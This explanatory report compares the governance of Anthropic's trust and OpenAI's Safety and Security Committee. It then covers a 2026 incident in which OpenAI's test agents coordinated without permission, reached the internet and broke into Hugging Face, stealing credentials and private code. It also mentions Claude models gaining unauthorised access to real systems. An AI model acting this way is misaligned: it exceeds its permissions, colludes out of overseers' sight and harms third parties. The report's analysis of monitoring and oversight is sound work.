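Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its offering documents on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). In September it asked shareholders to approve collective voting control for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps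 News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
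| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share lets the co-founders choose the directors the trust does not elect and decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on. It does not reduce the number of directors the trust elects. Lichtenberg reports that the co-founders could give away 98% of their shares without losing this control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three co-founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

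The co-founders' control largely answers an older worry about the trust, expressed in the June headline of Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fund managers who buy Class A stock cannot outvote the co-founders, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock.

But on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the co-founders can still overrule the trustees if the employees join them. That is odd for a body meant to check the company, because the people it oversees now have the power to set it aside. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. A similar alliance at Anthropic would have a legal way to overrule the trustees.

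Anthropic replies that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters report. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which gives them some credibility. They also have to win over the employees, many of whom presumably joined because they cared about safety. Founders who cannot lose a vote are probably a stronger defence than any trust against investors pushing Anthropic to cut corners. But their new power makes things worse if the founders themselves misjudge a model, and the trust is the only part of the structure designed to help in that case.

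The trust may matter more later. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough co-founders have left. For now, it shares control of the board with people who work at the company every day and know far more about the models than the trustees do.

It is unclear whether the trustees asked for the founders' share, bargained over it or were simply told it was coming. The share was the biggest change to Anthropic's governance since 2023, so knowing the trustees' part in it would make their influence much clearer.

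### Information and enforcement

Formally, the trustees have good access to information. Under an agreement described by Morley and colleagues, they may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This written right to ask is an improvement on the position of OpenAI's directors, who had to rely on two of Altman's subordinates and on what Altman chose to tell them.

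The trustees' right to request information is most useful when they know what to ask for. They will not request the results of a failed test they have never heard of, and Anthropic makes the first decision about whether a request is reasonable. The agreement's provision for "resources" could be its most valuable part if trustees used it to hire a few technical staff of their own, which would also partly make up for Christiano's departure.

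The company and its large, long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees, but they have little reason to object to a profitable model. Anthropic's public offering, however, made it easier to sue the directors over how they balance profit against the public benefit. While Anthropic was private, stockholders needed to hold 2% of the company to bring such a suit, a stake worth $30 billion at the offering's valuation. Now that its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough. A few concerned people could pool their savings to buy that much and argue that the board had neglected the mission, although courts give careful directors wide latitude. Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious can sue under the same rule.

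### Suppliers without votes

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion before the offering, about six times the cash it then had. Several of the companies that sell it computing power also finance it. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Broadcom will take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. Amazon, which has capped its stake at 12%, also releases money as Anthropic meets agreed milestones.

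These companies can influence the board without a vote. If the directors held back a major model for six months, revenue would probably fall short of Anthropic's plans, and some of Google's money might not arrive. Every director would know this, including those the trust elected. The Harvard chapter on "superstakeholders" predicted this kind of pressure, and changing who elects the board does little to relieve it. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the public copies of the contracts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a delay would cost.

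Under a related condition, employees who leave for a competitor lose their new Class E shares. Since these shares pay nothing, the employees would lose a vote but no money, which would do little to stop a walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

### Whether the trust has changed a decision

The board's membership is the clearest evidence that the trust has any effect. The trust chose at least three of the directors, and stockholders would probably have chosen different people. It is harder to find out how those directors have voted.

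Anthropic replaced its safety framework in February 2026. The earlier version had given the trustees advance notice of a decision to deploy a model, but no right to block it. Anthropic's announcements about Narasimhan in April and Bernanke in June both quote Shah on the trust's work, but neither mentions the new framework, so they don't show whether the trustees wanted the change, resisted it or had no strong opinion.

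On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three security incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It promised an in-depth analysis, planned an independent review with METR, a third-party evaluator, and later published some of the changes it had made. Its short summary of this response mentions METR but not the trust. The trustees may have insisted on the outside review, but Anthropic's managers may equally have thought of it themselves.

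Anthropic says that the trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society, and that Bernanke will contribute to its economic research. Private advice can work well because managers can accept it without admitting that they were about to make a mistake. But it leaves no public record, and after three years there is no public example of Anthropic delaying a release, adding a safeguard or turning down a contract because the trust objected.

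### Three years without a public fight

OpenAI's old board was tested when it used its strongest power and the limits of that power became public, but the trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management. There are several possible reasons. The trustees may have elected sensible directors who settle problems early, as the designers hoped. They may be too deferential to a company whose leaders they like and admire. Or Anthropic may not yet have wanted to do anything that a good trustee would have to oppose.

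Silence is weak evidence for any of these. OpenAI's board also looked quiet from outside until the day it dismissed Altman. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effective trust has a 20% chance of a public clash with management in its first three years, because most disagreements stay private, and that a deferential trust has a 2% chance. After three years without a clash, someone who at first thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that the trust is effective only from 50% to about 45% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98)).

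The trustees could provide better evidence without confronting Anthropic. They could publish a short annual account of the subjects they advised on and whether Anthropic followed the advice, leaving out dangerous or confidential details. Vox once proposed something similar for Google's council. The trustees could also explain why a board seat stayed empty all summer.

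## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees can affect one only through the directors they elect. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice. The attorneys general of California and Delaware backed the committee's powers by writing them into the restructuring agreements of October 2025. Its weaknesses are harder to judge from outside, because it meets in confidence and OpenAI has not published the documents that define its authority.

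### From Altman's panel to an independent committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, the month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Sam Altman. The remaining five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024), so six of the nine members worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's role might attract scrutiny because Leike had just accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

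Two outsiders joined over the summer. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment.

After its 90-day review, the panel recommended independent oversight, in effect advising the board to replace it. The board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Managers would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Along with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It had already reviewed the safety tests for o1, which OpenAI launched the same month as the update.

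Altman's departure from the committee removed its most obvious conflict of interest. Three months later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that could have mattered much more. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers over the business. OpenAI dropped the plan after pressure from the two attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and the SSC remained a committee of the nonprofit's board.

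### What OpenAI promised California

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded OpenAI's promises in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter thought the promises largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. Even so, the board could once have withdrawn those powers quietly, and OpenAI has now promised a public official that the SSC will have them.

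Under Clause 8, the charter of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, must require its board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers decisions by the SSC's members. This differs from other PBCs, whose directors have to balance profit against the public benefit.

It will not settle every argument, though, because OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. A director who sincerely thinks humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals can vote for an early release without considering profit. The memorandum also does not define "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain wants to know whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

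Under clause 9 of the memorandum, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and oversees the development and deployment of models. A nonprofit's committee has no automatic authority over a separate company, so the two organisations must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, but the public does not. The memorandum defines the right partly by a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published, and partly by the committee's practice before the restructuring. If the committee reviewed only major releases then, its approval right may cover only those.

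Clause 10 gives the committee's chair, who must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company, the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. As chair, Kolter also receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, plus any further material they get on safety and security. He should therefore know of a launch in advance if the company's directors do, rather than learn of it from Twitter, as Helen Toner did in 2022. But clause 10 does not entitle him to see the results of a failed test that managers withhold from the company's board.

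Clause 11 gives the SSC the power to require safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that OpenAI has set for itself. This discretion is useful because the thresholds come from a safety framework that OpenAI last updated in April 2025. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework contains no safeguards for models that reach its highest risk level, "critical". In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore had to work out the safeguards as it went along, and a committee that could only enforce written rules would have had little to apply.

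The SSC's power over models that OpenAI is still training or testing is less clear. Clause 9 covers development, but the strongest measure named in clause 11 is halting a release. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* objected that most of the danger comes from training and internal use. The objection has looked stronger since July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An approval right over development could plausibly extend to a training run, but only people who have seen the contract can tell.

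Clause 13 also entitles the nonprofit to free use of the company's employees, models and research, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could use these generous terms to borrow engineers and have them rerun a safety test, but someone at the nonprofit has to request this.

### How the attorneys general support the committee

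If the company released a model after the SSC ordered a halt, the nonprofit could sue under the approval contract or remove the company's directors. If the nonprofit's board did neither, members of the public could not force it to act, but an attorney general could go to court, because attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Under California's memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

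The attorneys general also get information that the public does not. Under clause 18, senior people from the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The clause does not mention the SSC, so the official who protects its powers has no scheduled meeting with it.

Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a new company mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint the directors. Under clause 11, it must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The attorney general cannot veto these changes under the memorandum, but three weeks is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. The nonprofit must pay for experts to help the attorney general review the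 transactions in clause 19, but it has no duty to pay for experts who could examine a model.

Delaware's published conditions mostly repeat California's, including the committee's power to halt a release that the risk thresholds would allow. They mainly add a second attorney general who can go to court, in the state whose law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors. Public supervision would therefore continue if a future attorney general in one of the two states lost interest.

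Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene even if the SSC itself let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That is right in principle, but such a case would be hard to win because the attorney general would need evidence of why the members voted as they did. The agreements protect the committee's powers better than they protect the public from its mistakes. An attorney general should get advance notice if OpenAI plans to remove the committee's power to halt releases, but may not be told if the committee never uses that power.

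### Two requests for delay

In a late 2025 interview with O'Brien, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or insisted on changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (quoted in Lopatto and Field, 2026). *Not For Private Gain* cites the trial transcript, in which he said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and that waiting for it had delayed the model. He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

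Kolter's testimony is better evidence than anything in the public record of Anthropic's trust. He was in a position to know, he was under oath, and he described a committee that used a limited power without causing a crisis. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 might have done better with a similar power. His testimony helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, but inventing a specific number in front of an opposing lawyer would have been risky.

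Not For Private Gain complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee used its power to delay releases. Without the models' names and the length of the delays, outsiders cannot distinguish a two-day wait for a missing chart from a two-month wait for a new safeguard. One or both delays may predate the restructuring, since the committee had this power from September 2024. The number of delays also means little without the number of releases the committee approved unchanged.

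The lack of pushback could be a good sign. Managers may respect the committee, or they may have learned to address its likely objections before bringing it a model. But the committee may also have asked only for changes that were easy for the company to accept. Kolter said, both to O'Brien and at the trial, that the committee can "request" a delay, whereas the memorandum lets it "require" safeguards. The difference has no effect while managers agree. If they ever refuse a request, the SSC will have to issue an order, and there is no public example of it doing so.

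OpenAI slowed some of its model development in response to the events of summer 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards. These delays must have been expensive, and they are what advocates of expert boards hope for. But the announcement does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which may have demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it later.

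OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the SSC makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. Сизов also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of its approach to safety. Astra was the first model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, so the conditions on which the committee approved it would reveal more about its oversight than the two earlier delays.

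The obvious place for OpenAI to publish this kind of information is the public report on its progress toward the mission, which clause 17 of the memorandum requires at least once a year. The first was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include when and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed a model. If OpenAI waited a few months and left out technical details, publishing this would give away very little to rivals or attackers.

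### The advocates' audit

In September 2026, shortly before the SSC gained a new member, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on each of its promises. The coalition's authors come from two campaigning groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. OpenAI had subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin, at his home during the Musk lawsuit. The grades are therefore critics' opinions, although the authors gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence for it.

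| Clause of the California memorandum | Advocates' grade | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8: Only the mission counts on safety | Potentially noncompliant | Safety incidents during the year |
| 9: The SSC's approval right | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| 10: The chair's independence and access | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair |
| 11: Power to halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
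| 13: Staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known oversight staff |
| 14: Second nonprofit-only director | To be determined | Nobody appointed yet |
| 18: Meetings with the attorney general | Presumed compliant | Nothing public about them |
| 19: Notice of major changes | Presumed compliant | No known change that needed notice |

The evidence does not fully support the poor grade on clause 8. The attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but it does not show that directors put profit first. They could have made a bad decision or heard about the problem too late. The grade on clause 13 is better supported. Half of the grades in the table are "presumed compliant", mainly because OpenAI has published so little.

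### Directors who sit on both boards

At the time of the audit, the boards of the nonprofit and the company were almost identical. A commenter on LessWrong counted nine people who sat on both, including Taylor and Altman, and Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also direct the company. If the nonprofit used its right to remove the company's directors to dismiss the whole board, those nine people would be dismissing themselves. Musk's lawyer raised this at the trial by asking Altman whether he could fire himself. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman resisted the question at first, then replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

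The overlap affects the SSC because the nonprofit's full board chooses its members and can change its powers. When O'Brien wrote about the committee, every member but Kolter also sat on the company's board. As company directors, they must consider investors' interests when they discuss prices or fundraising, but they must disregard those interests when they discuss whether a model is safe. Clause 21 of the memorandum requires people with both roles to attend annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

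A committee member who also directs the company has the advantage of hearing about a launch early, without depending on someone else to pass on the news. Clause 8 also gives the two boards the same duty on safety, so a shared member should face less conflict on safety than on most other subjects. Separate boards would still be better at catching mistakes, because a director who has already supported a launch plan at the company is unlikely to look at it afresh on behalf of the nonprofit.

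Investors also have some power over the company's directors. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain noted that the company's shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes (0.667 / 0.74). Even if they succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. Investors also cannot use this power to remove anyone from the SSC, because its members sit on it as directors of the nonprofit.

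Critics also worry about the directors' outside business interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain says that most of the directors have outside interests tied to OpenAI's business or the AI industry. Altman is no longer on the SSC, but he remains on both boards and owns about a third of Helion Energy, which is to supply power for OpenAI's data centres. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer valued that stake at about $1.6 billion.

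Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Recusal works well for a contract with Helion, because he can leave the room while the others vote. It works less well for a decision about how fast OpenAI should grow, which affects Helion indirectly and which a chief executive can hardly avoid. Directors whose companies are OpenAI customers could be biased in either direction, because a customer wants better models soon but also has a lot to lose if a model leaks its data. Clause 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

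The nonprofit has its own financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this interest could bias the SSC toward speed. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Delaying one model by a few weeks would have almost no effect on that growth, but years of steady caution might have a larger one. Clause 8 forbids the SSC's members to consider the nonprofit's financial interest, since the nonprofit is itself a stockholder.

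### Part-time members and their staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors with other work. In November 2025 Calvin told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he and his colleagues found no public sign that it had any staff of its own, though the nonprofit had hired several people to give away money. The SSC may have staff that OpenAI has not announced. But the advocates had said they would watch for hiring, among other things, and OpenAI could easily have corrected them.

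OpenAI's representatives gave partial answers at the trial. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams that evaluate models, build safeguards and investigate problems. Taylor said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Musk's lawyer asked why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees. According to the Daily Journal, Altman replied that the nonprofit's wealth was in shares it could not easily sell, and that it had not been able to make grants until very recently.

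Taylor's answer makes sense as a description of who does the research, and it would be wasteful for the nonprofit to build a second laboratory. But those 200 people work for the managers whom the SSC is supposed to check, and they could lose their jobs or teams if management reorganises. In August 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which Kolter had listed in May among the groups working on safety. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

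Altman's explanation does not cover oversight staff, because clause 13 lets the nonprofit use the company's employees free of charge. Independent specialists would also be affordable, since ten of them at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion that the nonprofit said in March 2026 it would spend over the following year. They could choose a few of the company's tests to check, read the raw results and talk to the engineers, which would give Kolter a second source of information when the company's briefing is incomplete.

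For now, worried employees can at least write to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did so in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed them. They also addressed the letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because they understood all three bodies to be responsible for overseeing safety.

### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the nonprofit appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. If the rest of the committee has not changed since late 2025, it now has five members, two of them specialists in machine learning.

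News reports disagree about what Christiano joined and what he left. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. But the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a director of the nonprofit only, and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano also wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board. He and the Foundation are better placed to know, so Axios seems to be mistaken.

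Axios also wrote in the past tense about his work at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the same department. The nonprofit's announcement, however, describes him as a current senior adviser at CAISI and lists the matters from which he will recuse himself there, which would be unnecessary if he had left. He therefore appears to have given up a larger role in government and kept an advisory one.

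Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline in clause 14 for having a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the condition, which requires the nonprofit to have at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's version is slightly less clear because it requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on that board. If "current" meant a director at the time of the agreement, Christiano would not count, and an existing director would have had to leave the company's board. "Current" more naturally means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. On that reading, OpenAI has kept its promise, though nine people still sit on both boards.

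Christiano's position has some advantages over his colleagues'. Investors cannot remove him, because he is not a director of the company, but as an observer he can hear what its directors discuss. On LessWrong he wrote that he owns no OpenAI shares. When asked, he also confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021, which he had not discussed publicly before. According to commenters, the agreement restricted criticism of OpenAI and put former employees' shares at risk if they broke it. Christiano disagreed with the legal analysis that one of them cited. One commenter had agreed that his silence was a reason to doubt he would speak out, but found his explanation reasonable.

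Other commenters thought Christiano should not have joined at all. One argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another replied that it was reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stayed independent. Researchers have relied on Christiano's public writing for years, and as a director he cannot comment as freely on OpenAI. Whether joining was worth that loss depends on what he can change inside the company, and the SSC's confidentiality may prevent outsiders from ever finding out.

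Christiano was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024, so within three years he has served on the safety-focused governance bodies of two direct rivals. METR, the third-party evaluator that published findings on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, began as part of his Alignment Research Center. He now helps oversee OpenAI's response to an investigation by people who used to work for his organisation. That may make him take their findings more seriously than another director would, but OpenAI would have few experts to choose from if it wanted one with no connection to any of the parties.

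## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and the dismissal of three safety researchers

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but the model behind the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in separate environments began exchanging messages without permission. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied private code.

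By the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the attack. The attack tested whether the SSC would learn of a danger inside the company in time. The dismissals raised doubts about whether employees would still feel able to report such a danger.

### Who decided what

OpenAI published its main account on 26 August, in a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table combines both documents with the company's announcements from July to September.

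| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Who acted | Sign in OpenAI's accounts that the SSC knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | None |
| 27 June | Staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the test continue | On-call response staff | None |
| 5–7 July | Staff repaired a compromised server, and hacking tests resumed | Security staff made the repairs; OpenAI does not name who approved the restart | None |
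| 19–20 July | OpenAI found the agents' activity, stopped the test and made the link to Hugging Face | Incident responders | None before 21 July |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model | Not named | The SSC was receiving briefings on new controls |
| By 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | Not named | Not mentioned |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the largest run | Not named | Not mentioned |

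Agents first reached the internet through the compromised server on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. During that time, at least two groups of employees saw part of the problem. The on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using an internal server as a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server's failure on 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

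So the SSC probably didn't know either, since managers cannot brief directors on something they haven't heard about. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to receive what the company's directors receive, but that would not have helped him. In September Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

The advocates cite the decision of 27 June as evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. In the on-call staff's defence, models are meant to attack things in a hacking test, so an agent probing a network may have looked like it was doing what it was meant to do. People who watch such tests every day are likely to get used to alarming behaviour, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to stop a test entirely to them.

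Resuming the tests on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders had found that someone or something had gained an administrator's control of the server. They took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaw and reported it to the software's maker. These repairs were sensible, but the responders treated the event as a security fault and left the agents' behaviour unexplained. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the rules were unclear in July.

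OpenAI conceded in its summary that some of the warning signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI detected unusual activity on its internal systems, and the next day its staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI's first public statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is accurate about the alert, but the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

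OpenAI had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what these agents had done, so this estimate may be too favorable. Still, it suggests that a rule requiring monitoring of every dangerous test might have done more good in July than a vote by directors.

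### What the committee heard

The earliest public evidence that the SSC knew about the attack dates from 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on strict new controls that were slowing its research. It also said the committee would oversee its review of the attack. A week later, OpenAI added that it would discuss the completed review's results with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders.

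At the end of its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the investigation and repairs had gone through its usual safety governance, and it described the SSC as providing independent board-level oversight. It did not give the date of the committee's first briefing or an example of a change the committee had made. When directors hear about controls that managers have already imposed, they may be supervising the response closely or only being kept informed.

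In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the SSC had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation and in the work with outside auditors, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. He asked for answers by 24 September. He described the SSC as a body that makes recommendations to the board, but since September 2024 it has also had the power to halt a release. Blumenthal seems not to have known this, even though he has his own AI evaluation bill, which suggests that OpenAI has not explained the committee's powers very well.

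Some of his other questions were based on claims by outsiders. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and suggested that the company had known by June and cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI had another warning before the attack, and the SSC should have heard about it too.

The committee's role in the August decisions is also unclear. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the attack to harden its systems. These explanations are compatible, since the company had both reasons to slow down.

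The restart on 28 August matters more for oversight. OpenAI wrote that it resumed its largest run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say who had checked that they were. If the SSC did, the restart would be the best available example of the committee using its authority over training. If managers checked their own work, they repeated one of the weaknesses of the July restart, though with much better safeguards.

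### Risks before release

The restructuring agreements cover this kind of danger. Under California's memorandum, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, the SSC oversees and reviews safety and security processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The committee therefore had authority over how OpenAI tested its prototype, but it seems to have had no occasion to use that authority.

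A release gives the committee an occasion to review a model. Managers choose a date, collect the test results and bring them to the committee, which can ask for more evidence or refuse. But training and testing go on all the time, so part-time directors could not sensibly approve every run. They may never review a prototype that the company will not sell.

Reviewing releases can also add to the danger. OpenAI tests how much harm a model could do by switching off some of its protections, and it was running this kind of test on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A committee that asks for stronger evidence before a release may be asking for more of these tests, so it should also ask where they take place and who monitors them.

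The SSC could do this by setting rules in advance. It could require managers to report within a day whenever a model reaches the internet without permission. The committee would then have heard about the problem in late May, with about six weeks to respond. If a model broke into a system, the SSC could also forbid anyone to resume the test until somebody outside the testing team agreed. The question of whether to resume would then have come up by 7 July, four days before the break-in. Four days is a short time for a committee to meet, so the SSC would probably need to let its chair or a trusted engineer order a temporary halt.

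Even so, the committee might still not have acted. In May it would have learned that some agents had left notes asking one another for files and that one had got onto the internet. The team that saw this firsthand did not understand how serious it was. Kolter, as a machine learning specialist, might have understood, but that is a guess.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test.

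This is an improvement that does not depend on directors being available at night. OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart after a model misbehaves. Its published plan for handling such incidents gives the SSC no specific part in those decisions, so the company may be clarifying its managers' authority while leaving the board's role undefined.

### METR's investigation

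OpenAI brought in METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report, two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They took no payment. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

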